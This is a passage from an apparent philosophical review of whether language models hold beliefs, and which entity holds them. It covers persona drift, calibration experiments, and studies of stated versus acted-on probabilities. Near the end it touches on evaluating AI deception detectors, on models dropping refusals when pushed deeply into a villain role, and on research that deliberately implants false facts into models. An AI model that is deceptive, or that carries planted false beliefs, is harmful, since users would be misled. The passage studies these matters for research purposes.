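| Persona | A character, such as the helpful assistant | Yes, though the same character may not believe it in other conversations |
| Product | A model with saved memory and tools | Yes, and next week too if it saves a note |

### The model and the machines it runs on

In everyday talk, people usually treat the model as the believer, saying that GPT or Claude believes something. This works well enough for much of what a model learned in training. Nearly every instance will name Paris as the capital of France because they share the same weights.

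In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers nevertheless denies that we are talking to the model. Beckmann and Butlin list his reasons. A model is an abstract object, like a mathematical function, and could exist without running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits them all. We can avoid the first objection by talking about the model as it runs. The other two are serious objections to saying that the model believes Sydney's fridge is empty, but they hardly count against the belief about Paris, which doesn't need to change during a conversation and fits the model's behavior in almost all of them.

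Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion from interpretivism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Interpretivists can also use successful prediction to choose the believer. They look for whatever we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman find that instances pass this test but the model as a whole does not. On their account, an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals its prompt specifies.

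The hardware is a worse candidate than the model. A data centre in New York may process Sydney's first message and one in Texas her second, while each chip works on other people's conversations at the same time. If the believer were a machine, her shopping list would be the work of more than one believer.

### The conversation

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks these facts about hardware show that no single partner is present throughout a chat. He calls the impression of one the "persisting interlocutor illusion", though he allows that a model might have mental states for an instant, while it computes a single token. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online essay that disputes his view, quotes his analogy with British patients who see a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes do not make the next doctor the same person as the last, and Birch thinks a chatbot's transcript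 is like those notes.

Chalmers replies with the example of an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines all over the world. It keeps its contents, and nobody calls it an illusion. This is a good answer to the worry about being spread across many places, but a cart doesn't believe anything. Birch could accept that the cart is real and still insist that a believer needs closer links between its earlier and later states.

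Beckmann and Butlin argue that a language model has such links. The network stores some of the numbers that its layers compute for each token. At a later token, it retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to its current activity. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by present standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). Unlike a set of notes, some of these links carry information that isn't in the text yet, such as a plan for how a line will end. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found activity representing "rabbit" before the model began its answer, which ended in "a starving rabbit".

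The reply has a weak point, because data centres don't usually send the stored numbers when a conversation moves to another machine. The new machine recomputes them from the transcript, but it uses the same weights, so it gets almost exactly the same numbers. Birch's analogy would hold only if the second doctor were a duplicate of the first, with the same brain and the same past. Beckmann and Butlin allow that one might describe this as either one instance with interruptions or a series of near-identical instances. The choice of description makes little difference for a belief about a fridge.

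Some services switch models within one chat, sending easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. Chalmers wants the interlocutor to survive this switch, so he identifies it with a thread, which is a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to identify it with a single instance, since a new model can't use the old one's stored numbers and has to compute its own. If the switch came just after the words "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit" instead of ending it with "rabbit", as the old model would have.

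Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers a more extreme case, in which two different models alternate at every token, and expects that the resulting text would still make sense. Chalmers would presumably have to count one interlocutor here, while Beckmann and Butlin would have to count two believers taking turns several times a second, and both conclusions are awkward. In ordinary use, however, the dispute affects only some beliefs. Sydney's remark about the fridge is in the transcript, so any competent model that takes over will also treat the fridge as empty. A plan or suspicion that was never written down may be lost when the model changes.

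### The character

An instance can also change character while the model stays the same. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think a new being, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Aura has projects that the ordinary assistant lacks, and says it is conscious. If Sydney's assistant turned into Aura halfway through the shopping list, one set of beliefs and desires would no longer predict the whole conversation.

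Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that at least some characters have a definite basis in the network, which makes Aura harder to dismiss as a passing performance than it was two years ago. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity, called persona vectors, that go with traits such as malice or flattery. They can make a model show more or less of a trait by adding or subtracting its pattern. One group averaged the activity of three models while they played 275 roles, from librarian to ghost. In all three models, the roles differed most in how close they came to the ordinary assistant. In a conversation designed to bring out Aura, the activity drifted steadily away from the assistant's, and when the researchers kept it close to the assistant's, Aura disappeared.

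Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had already produced Aura. They shifted the numbers stored for the chatbot's earlier turns towards the assistant character, without changing any of the text, and then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift and a "language model" every time with it. So the character depended partly on something that was not in the transcript, which is further evidence against Birch's comparison with notes.

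Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of making the character the believer. The first is to say that a new believer begins whenever the character changes within a conversation. This gives each believer a coherent set of attitudes, but a new Aura would have access to everything the assistant had learned, including the news about the fridge, so it would begin with another believer's memories. They compare Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. People said he was "no longer Gage", but hardly anyone thinks that the old Gage died and a stranger inherited his memories. The comparison favours treating the conversation as one believer with a new personality.

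Alternatively, the same character might count as one believer in every conversation where the same model produces it. Suppose someone's account is deleted and they get the same model to produce Aura again. It seems natural to say they have got Aura back, at least to some extent. Yet the new Aura remembers nothing of the old one, and two Auras talking to different people can learn incompatible things. This proposal also requires characters to have reasonably sharp boundaries, because otherwise there would be no fact about whether the second Aura was the same character or just a similar one. The evidence for such boundaries is limited so far, and the study of 275 roles covered only three open models, all much smaller than the leading ones.

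### Role play and the question of who is playing

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, makes the character central in a different way. His *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argued that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) then suggested describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can keep using the vocabulary of folk psychology without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. When an actor plays Othello, Othello believes that Desdemona is unfaithful, but the actor doesn't. On this view, the assistant likewise believes that Sydney's fridge is empty, and whatever produces the assistant's lines need not believe anything. In a second version, which Shanahan (2024) also uses, the model plays a set of possible characters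 at once, each consistent with the conversation so far.

An actor playing Othello has beliefs of his own. He knows that he is on a stage, he knows what Othello thinks, and he wants the audience to be convinced. Shevlin (2026) objects in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that analogies with role play typically presuppose an underlying agent of this kind. If the model is like the actor, we still need to know what it believes, apart from the character's beliefs. If nothing corresponds to the actor, it isn't clear what it means to say that a character is being played.

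Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, accept that there is no actor but draw the opposite conclusion from Shanahan's. They imagine two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as a Ruthless Queen and Callum as a rambling bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court, so by an interpretivist's standards she looks like a believer. But he can predict it equally well from what Roberta believes about the Queen and wants from the game, which also accounts for the moments when Roberta drops the act to argue about the rules. Adding minds for the two characters would explain nothing more, so there is no reason to count the Queen's.

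Keeling and Street argue that this simpler explanation isn't available for a chatbot. Several models may contribute to one character, and even a single model shows no coherent psychology apart from the assistant. So the character is the best candidate for the believer, provided that attributing beliefs to it helps with prediction. To show that it does, they contrast the assistant with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways asked to predict Wilson's behaviour from his "beliefs" would have no reason to agree, because nothing Wilson does could correct them, whereas two users predicting whether an assistant will refuse a request can find out who was right. Keeling and Street offer this only as a plausible case for people who already accept interpretivism. A representationalist would still want to find the state that represents the empty fridge,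 and would have to look for it inside a model.

Some evidence suggests that what counts as the believer depends on how deeply a model takes on a role. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, in which models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact while they convincingly played historical figures. Fine-tuning that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations much more. Similarly, an assistant asked to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. So when the assistant plays Darwin, the assistant seems to be the player, and its beliefs are the ones to ask about. It is less clear whether anything plays the assistant, and Keeling and Street may be right that nothing does.

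### The product with memory and tools

Shanahan's 2022 paper also considered the whole system that contains a model. He thought it at least made sense to talk about such a system having beliefs, but he denied that a simple question-answering program had any, because it doesn't inhabit the world its users share. The case is stronger for a product with tools. If Sydney's app can read a camera in her fridge, it can detect that she was wrong and take beer off the list, and if it saves a note, it can use that information in a later conversation.

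These are good reasons to choose the product as the believer when the question is what an assistant will do for one user over several months. But a saved note has no effect until an instance reads it, and the company can replace the model or edit the character without changing the note. The believer also has to be Sydney's copy of the product, with her notes, because the app across all its customers would believe that "the user's fridge" is both full and empty.

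### An experiment with branching conversations

How much the choice between model and instance matters is partly an empirical question. If all instances of a model reached the same conclusions from the same material, we could attribute those conclusions to the model without losing anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which is mainly about whether beliefs predict what models do, includes an experiment on this question.

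Smolin and Wilder gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, cases from three domains: diagnosing kidney disease, forecasting social-science experiments, and the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In a Werewolf case, the model read a transcript of a game and reasoned about how likely it was that a certain player was a werewolf, without being told to give a number. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, repeating the request produces different reasoning. Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case, then continued from each one five separate times, asking for a probability. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 reports per model and domain.

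To find out how much the opening mattered, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Take a single case with two openings and two reports from each:

| Opening | Reports | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dwells on the player's evasive answers | 50%, 70% | 60% |
| Dwells on the player's helpful suggestions | 30%, 50% | 40% |

The overall average is 50%. The four reports differ from it by 0, 20, 20 and 0 points, so the average squared difference, or variance, is (0 + 400 + 400 + 0) / 4 = 200. Each opening's average is 10 points from the overall average, so the variance between openings is 100. Each report is 10 points from its own opening's average, so the variance within openings is also 100. The opening therefore accounts for 100 / 200, or half, of the variation. It would have accounted for none of the variation if both openings had led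 to reports of 30% and 70%, and for all of it if every report had matched its opening's average. With so few reports, the averages would differ somewhat by chance alone, and the standard calculation allows for this.

Smolin and Wilder's results were typically around 0.5, as in the example. In a further test, they sampled 20 openings per case and asked 16 questions after each. Three questions were about probability, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to vote the player out. They used the answers to one type of question to predict the answers to the other. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same opening. Answers from a different opening usually still helped somewhat.

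So instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs about a case, but the reasoning that each one happens to produce also shifts its answers, and it is sometimes worth attributing a suspicion to one instance and not to the model. The figure of 0.5 is a share of the variation within a case, so it doesn't mean that half of a belief belongs to the instance and half to the model. If every instance thinks that one player is almost certainly innocent and another almost certainly guilty, the calculation leaves out that agreement. The figure also doesn't measure how large the variation is, and half of a two-point spread would hardly matter.

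The experiment also does not show that the instance is the believer. The five reports from one opening came from five separate continuations, which shared that opening but were no longer the same conversation. The shared text could explain their agreement, since two people who have read the same argument might well agree more than two who have read different ones. Chalmers could say that each continuation belongs to its own thread. Someone who thinks the believer is the assistant character could say that one character drew different conclusions when given different reasons. Distinguishing the thread from the instance would require giving an opening to a different model and seeing how much of the effect remained. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled which entity has the beliefs.

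### How a wrong choice shows itself

The most common symptom of choosing the wrong believer is a contradiction. Suppose one user credibly tells a chatbot that a certain minister resigned this morning, and another credibly tells it that she is still in office. Each instance will answer based on what it was told. If the believer is the model, it now believes both that the minister has resigned and that she hasn't. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a case like this as an objection to treating a character as one believer across conversations. They reply that such a believer would have many separate branches, which may believe different things, just as one person does at different times. This lets us keep a single believer, but to predict an answer we still need to know which branch will give it.

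The mistake matters more when researchers are looking for lies. They often call a model deceptive if it says one thing in a neutral conversation and the opposite under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the prompt applying the pressure may have changed what the model believes, in which case both statements are honest. They are also unsure whether a model told to play a deceptive character is itself deceiving anyone. Before calling a contradiction a lie, we would need to show that whoever made the second statement still believed the first.

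Choosing too small a believer causes the opposite problem. If a developer has fine-tuned a false date into a model, thousands of instances will repeat it, and someone who treats each instance as a separate believer will be surprised every time. Within a single conversation, predictions based on the assistant's earlier attitudes may fail at once if a user tells it to act as a villain or, in Congdon's example, to behave as a Python interpreter and output only code.

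In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) considers what a chatbot's "I" might refer to and finds several of the same candidates, from the model to the suspended state of one conversation, so asking the chatbot what the believer is is unlikely to help. Changing one thing at a time is more useful. Suppose two conversations contain different information and produce conflicting answers. If the conflict goes away when both get the same information, the chosen believer was probably too large. But if one instance, in one character and given no new information, says that the fridge is empty and then plans a dinner around the food in it, choosing a smaller believer won't remove the conflict, and there is reason to doubt the belief attribution itself.

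## Checking whether the attribution is correct by ordinary standards

Some belief attributions are false. It is wrong to say that Smith, the Linux enthusiast, believes Windows is the best operating system, whether or not beliefs are natural properties. Attributions to AI systems can be false in the same way, and then there is no belief whose reality we could grade. So before applying the three criteria, we have to check that the attribution meets the ordinary standards for saying that someone believes something. These standards are so familiar in the case of people that they rarely need explaining, but philosophers disagree about how strict they are for AI systems, and researchers have only recently begun to measure whether models meet them.

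### Judging belief by its surface

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2026), argues that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, meaning how they act, reason and feel, and not on how their brain or program works. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A woman who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. She may keep quiet if the friend is sensitive, and she might wear some herself to put off an unwanted suitor. For Schwitzgebel, having the belief is just having this pattern of dispositions across a wide variety of situations. He compares beliefs with personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but an alien with a completely different brain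 would be just as extraverted if it acted and felt the same way.

Schwitzgebel's main argument is that this matches how people judge particular cases. Aliens such as Rudolfo seem to have beliefs, however strange their internal workings. It also seems wrong to say that someone with no tendency to avoid, criticise or dislike plaid dungarees finds them hideous, even if that person's brain is just like ours.

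Schwitzgebel also asks us to imagine discovering that some of our friends have an unusual inner architecture, and deciding to say that they "schmelieve" things instead of believing them. We would soon want a third word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, and we would use it most of the time, because we rarely know what a new acquaintance's inner architecture is. He thinks "believe" already is that word, or should be.

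Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider this unscientific. Schwitzgebel answers that a theory built on human architecture would be a theory of humans, and would exclude aliens and AI systems before anyone had looked at what they do. A representationalist could still object that people recognise gold by its colour and weight, but its atoms make it gold. That is a fair objection to Schwitzgebel's account of what belief is, but it doesn't affect his account of how people recognise belief, which is what matters when we check an attribution by ordinary standards.

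Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface pattern of belief. We want to know what a friend thinks of our new boyfriend's plaid dungarees partly to predict what she will say, but also because we care what she privately thinks. If she consistently criticised plaid but secretly delighted in it, we would hesitate to say that she found it hideous. Schwitzgebel concludes that something with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer, since it would have one important part of the usual pattern, the behaviour, but lack another, the experience. But he grants that we often care much more about behaviour than about inner life, and he has no strong objection to defining belief by behaviour alone.

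The requirement that a believer be conscious is hard to apply to AI systems. Schwitzgebel reports that most scientists and most of the public think current systems are not meaningfully conscious, but he expects this agreement to break down soon. He doubts that any test could restore it, because each test would rest on assumptions about consciousness that some experts reject. A hospital still needs to say whether its robot knows where the pills are, so he introduced belief*, which requires only the behaviour associated with belief.

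### The five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for a language model to have a belief* with a certain content. To illustrate them, suppose Sydney has told her assistant that her fridge is empty.

1. *The model consistently affirms the content when directly asked.* If Sydney asks what is in her fridge, the assistant answers that there is nothing in it.
2. *It frequently brings up the content where it is relevant to something else.* If she asks what she could cook tonight, the assistant mentions that she will have to go shopping first.
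3. *It rarely denies the content, professes ignorance of it, or denies what obviously follows from it.* The assistant doesn't tell her to use up the cheese, or say that it has no idea what food she has.
4. *It commonly draws straightforward conclusions that matter to what it is about to write.* If Sydney adds that the shops close at six and asks for a plan for the evening, the plan has her leaving before six. Schwitzgebel also accepts a model that doesn't state the conclusion but enters a state that makes stating it later more likely.
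5. *These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.* Twenty messages later the assistant still treats the fridge as empty, but it stops doing so if Sydney says that her flatmate has been to the supermarket.

Words such as "frequently" and "commonly" are vague, and Schwitzgebel regards this as an advantage. Ordinary attributions to people are vague too, and people are far from perfectly consistent. He recommends asking whether an attribution fits well enough for the purpose at hand. A user planning dinner can tolerate an occasional error about the fridge, but a hospital needs greater reliability about pills.

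A robot that moves around a shared space can show more of the pattern than a text-only model can. If a nurse's assistant robot left the pills in the second drawer yesterday, and someone moves them while it is away, we can see whether it goes to the second drawer at pill time. Developmental psychologists use the same set-up to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. A robot with the belief* would also tell others that the pills are in that drawer. If it found the drawer empty, it would search, call for help or ask whether somebody had moved the pills, rather than go to the patient without them.

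In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet his conditions, because they contradicted themselves too often and were too easily talked out of what they had said. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Even then, he thought models did well enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

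That verdict is now of historical interest, since both models are long out of date. The waffle example was also never very strong, because a person with no settled opinion about breakfast might answer just as erratically, and we would conclude that they had no belief about it. But Schwitzgebel was right to judge each content separately, since the same model could have a belief* about Paris and none about manganese.

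### Posłajko's demand for motives and plans

Posłajko also thinks that we attribute beliefs on superficial evidence, so Schwitzgebel expected him to welcome the idea that robots can have beliefs. Posłajko replied that anyone who relies on such evidence still needs some way to say that a system only *seems* to believe things. Even Dennett, who for decades defended the idea that machines can have beliefs, eventually called language models "counterfeit people". A representationalist can justify such a verdict by pointing to how the system works inside, and a dualist by denying that it has experiences, but someone who judges by dispositions can only point to more dispositions.

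Posłajko therefore looks at how rich the whole pattern is. He imagines a chatbot combined with a robot vacuum cleaner. It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to carry out tasks it was given. It might well meet Schwitzgebel's conditions if its answers were consistent enough. Posłajko doubts that it is a believer, because nothing it does would justify saying it has plans or motives of its own. In people, beliefs constantly interact with desires, intentions and projects. He suggests that a genuine believer must be interpretable as an independent planner that acts for its own reasons. He calls these thoughts preliminary.

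This is partly right. A belief leads to action only in combination with desires, so a system without any desires would give us very little evidence of what it believes. But the vacuum cleaner does have goals, and it is not obvious why it should matter that somebody else chose them. If a nurse fetches pills only because a doctor told her to, she still believes that they are in the second drawer. Posłajko's standard also applies to the believer as a whole, so a robot that fails it has no beliefs about anything, including where the pills it reliably finds are kept. His condition may be a better test of whether something is an agent in its own right than of whether it believes a particular thing.

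The disagreement affects some systems much more than others. Sydney's shopping assistant could meet Schwitzgebel's conditions but would probably fail Posłajko's. An AI agent that spends hours on a task, breaks it into steps and changes course when a step fails behaves like a planner, though perhaps not an independent one. Posłajko adds that even if we can extend the word "belief" to robots, we should ask whether doing so would serve our social and moral aims. That is a reasonable question about how to use the word, but answering it wouldn't help us predict what the robot will do.

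### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Schwitzgebel's conditions don't specify how much consistency is enough. Smolin and Wilder quantify this for beliefs about how likely something is. They reason that if a model has a degree of belief about whether a patient is ill, that one quantity should explain its answers to many different questions about the patient. An observer who has seen some of the answers should be able to predict the rest.

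They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of the three domains from the branching experiment: kidney disease, Werewolf and social-science forecasting. In forecasting, the unknown was which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result.

Every case came with the same 16 questions as in that experiment. Three were about likelihood, and the answers were a probability, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the range in which the probability fell. The other 13 were about decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 used three framings with four versions each.

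The framings make it possible to ask the same thing in different words. One patient was a 70-year-old man with no high blood pressure and no diabetes. Let *p* be the probability that he has kidney disease, and compare three questions:

- *Threshold:* screen him if the probability is at least one third. The answer is yes if *p* ≥ 1/3.
- *Bet:* accept a bet that wins 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. On average, the bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points, which is positive if *p* is above 1/3.
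- *Costs:* decide whether to screen him, given that missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy man. Not screening has an expected cost of 2*p* and screening one of 1 − *p*, so screening is better if *p* is above 1/3.

A model that puts his risk at 40% should therefore answer yes all three times, and would gain an average of 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 points from the bet. At 30% it should answer no all three times, because the bet would lose 0.1 points on average. Smolin and Wilder also used bets that could win 4, 9 and 19 points, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. The equivalence assumes the model maximizes its average points, and a cautious bettor might reasonably want better odds.

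Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which stands for the degree of belief:

z ~ P(η), and aⱼ | z ~ Fⱼ(z), independently for j = 1, …, 16

Here P(η) is the spread of beliefs across cases, which they estimate from the data, and aⱼ is the answer to question j. "Independently" means that once *z* is fixed, the answers have nothing else in common. Without further restrictions this would be empty, because a single number can encode anything. The digits of a long enough decimal could spell out all 16 answers. So Smolin and Wilder allow only a simple relationship between belief and decision:

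logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief makes a "yes" more likely. A larger βⱼ makes the answer switch more sharply, and αⱼ and βⱼ together determine the point at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The table shows two invented models that both switch at a probability of one third, one with β = 1 and α = 0.69, the other with β = 4 and α = 2.77.

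| Degree of belief *z* | Chance of "yes" if β = 1 | Chance of "yes" if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 6% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |

For the question that asks for a probability, they assume that the reported number varies around *z*:

a | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This distribution has mean *z*, and a larger φ means that the reports lie closer to *z*. The hidden number is therefore on the ordinary probability scale, where a *z* of 0.4 corresponds to an average report of 40%.

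Smolin and Wilder fitted these equations for each language model and domain, then tested them on cases they had held back. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often a prediction puts two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to rise with *z*, but gradually and noisily, as in the β = 1 column, whereas the decisions of strong models came closer to a sharp switch.

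Two more complicated versions, one with two hidden numbers instead of one and the other with more flexible curves, did no better. If a model had one tendency that governed its bets and another that governed its medical advice, for example, two numbers should have predicted its answers better than one.

A harder test was whether the predictions carry over to questions of a kind the fit had never included. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for every framing:

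logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β · (logit(z) − logit(τⱼ))

Here τⱼ is the threshold that the question implies, such as one third for the 2-to-1 bet. They fitted α and β on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then fitted on two domains and predicted the third, and finally did both at once. For the strongest models, the ordering remained nearly perfect, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. Wording also affected weaker models more, and they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made an equivalent medical decision. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

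Their results also bear on whether we can ask a model what it believes. For the best models, the single reported probability had more than 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers. The reported probability was much less predictive for weak models.

This is good evidence that strong models meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for the beliefs it covers. The models affirm the contents, act on them and apply them to new questions, with a consistency that his periodic-table example lacked. But all the questions about a case concerned the same unknown, and each called for a single answer. A hospital risk calculator that computed one score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then compared it with the threshold in each question, would pass the medical part perfectly, yet few people would say that it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic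 could grant all their results and still deny that the results show belief. A language model differs from the calculator in the range of other things it can do with the same information, and that range is closer to what Posłajko asks about.

### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

Other researchers have found plenty of incoherence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model $100 and the market's odds, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Six of the seven models always chose the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin, so trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain this.

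The models saw the market's odds only when they came to bet, so some of them may have revised their estimates at that point. But this explains little, because moving part of the way towards the market's estimate doesn't change which bet is better. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market's odds imply 60%, "yes" is the better bet, and it still is if the model lowers its estimate to 65%.

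Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool to use only when unsure. The models searched somewhat more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate at best and absent in some models. When a user told them that an answer was wrong, they sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident about and defended ones they had been unsure about. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models gave useful estimates of their own confidence but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake made it wiser to decline.

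Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are partly right. The models may have no fixed confidence that guides what they do, or they may have one that the researchers measured poorly. The consistency between confidence and action depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On a scale from −1 to +1, it averaged 0.36 when they asked the models to state a probability and 0.61 when they counted how often a model repeated the same answer.

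A mismatch can also come from a model's preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A model that says an event is 60% likely and then refuses a 2-to-1 bet on it may believe what it says but dislike betting. We would consider that possibility for a person, and we should also consider it for a model before withdrawing the belief attribution.

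Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test of stated beliefs that assumes nothing about the model's preferences. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If that figure reflects all the information the model uses, the patients it diagnoses with the disease should be no more likely to have it than the patients it doesn't. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions reflect information that the stated figure leaves out. The test also requires decisions to move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues proved that an outside observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences, and allows it to be somewhat erratic, can test only these two conditions.

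Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the requirement that the decision add no information about who was ill beyond the stated probability. For most of the models, the failure was small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Decisions moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in one. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model behaves like someone who holds the belief, since, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated liar could pass.

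These findings conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they appear to. Pal and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a moderate tendency for models that were better at a task to act more consistently on it. Yamin and colleagues compared decisions with one stated number, whereas Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from many answers and treated each as a noisy sign of it. When they applied Yamin and colleagues' requirement to the inferred belief, capable models violated it by less than 5%. Some of the violations Yamin and colleagues found may therefore come from error in measuring the belief.

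### Whether beliefs have to obey the laws of probability

Another complaint is that models' beliefs are mathematically inconsistent. Suppose a model estimates that half of all babies with certain symptoms have jaundice, and that the risk of serious illness is 20% with jaundice and 10% without it. Its estimate of the overall risk should then be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. Yamin and colleagues checked for this kind of consistency and found large errors in every model they tested. The models whose decisions best matched their stated beliefs did no better on this check than the rest.

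Models also depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, the odds are 1 to 4. A symptom three times as common among the sick as among the healthy should raise the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. With some, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to use learned rules of thumb. These rules often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so reasoning correctly from them can produce worse results.

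It would be odd to deny that a doctor has beliefs because she uses a rule of thumb instead of doing the arithmetic. People often break the laws of probability, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Schwitzgebel's conditions require only straightforward inferences, and combining three percentages into an overall risk is not straightforward for most people. So errors like these count against a precise attribution, such as "it believes the risk is exactly 15%", much more than against "it believes the baby is probably fine".

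Models are also becoming more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely, at least before fine-tuning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, but often break basic rules of probability when researchers collect the probabilities in separate conversations. So it again matters whether we attribute beliefs to an instance or to the model as a whole, because an instance might have a coherent set of beliefs that the model lacks. The models still couldn't update accurately without reasoning first.

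Stability, Schwitzgebel's fifth condition, is harder for a model to meet when nothing in the text helps it stay consistent. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, researchers told models to choose a secret target and answer a player's yes-or-no questions about it, as in Twenty Questions. The models had trouble keeping the same target from turn to turn. If we say at the start of such a game that a model believes the answer is "elephant", there may be nothing in its later replies to make this true.

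### False facts planted on purpose

In most of these experiments, nobody knew in advance what the model ought to believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead tried to give a model particular false beliefs and then examined how deeply the model held them. They chose 24 false facts and sorted them into four groups by plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Next came false claims about earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of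 distance instead of the square.

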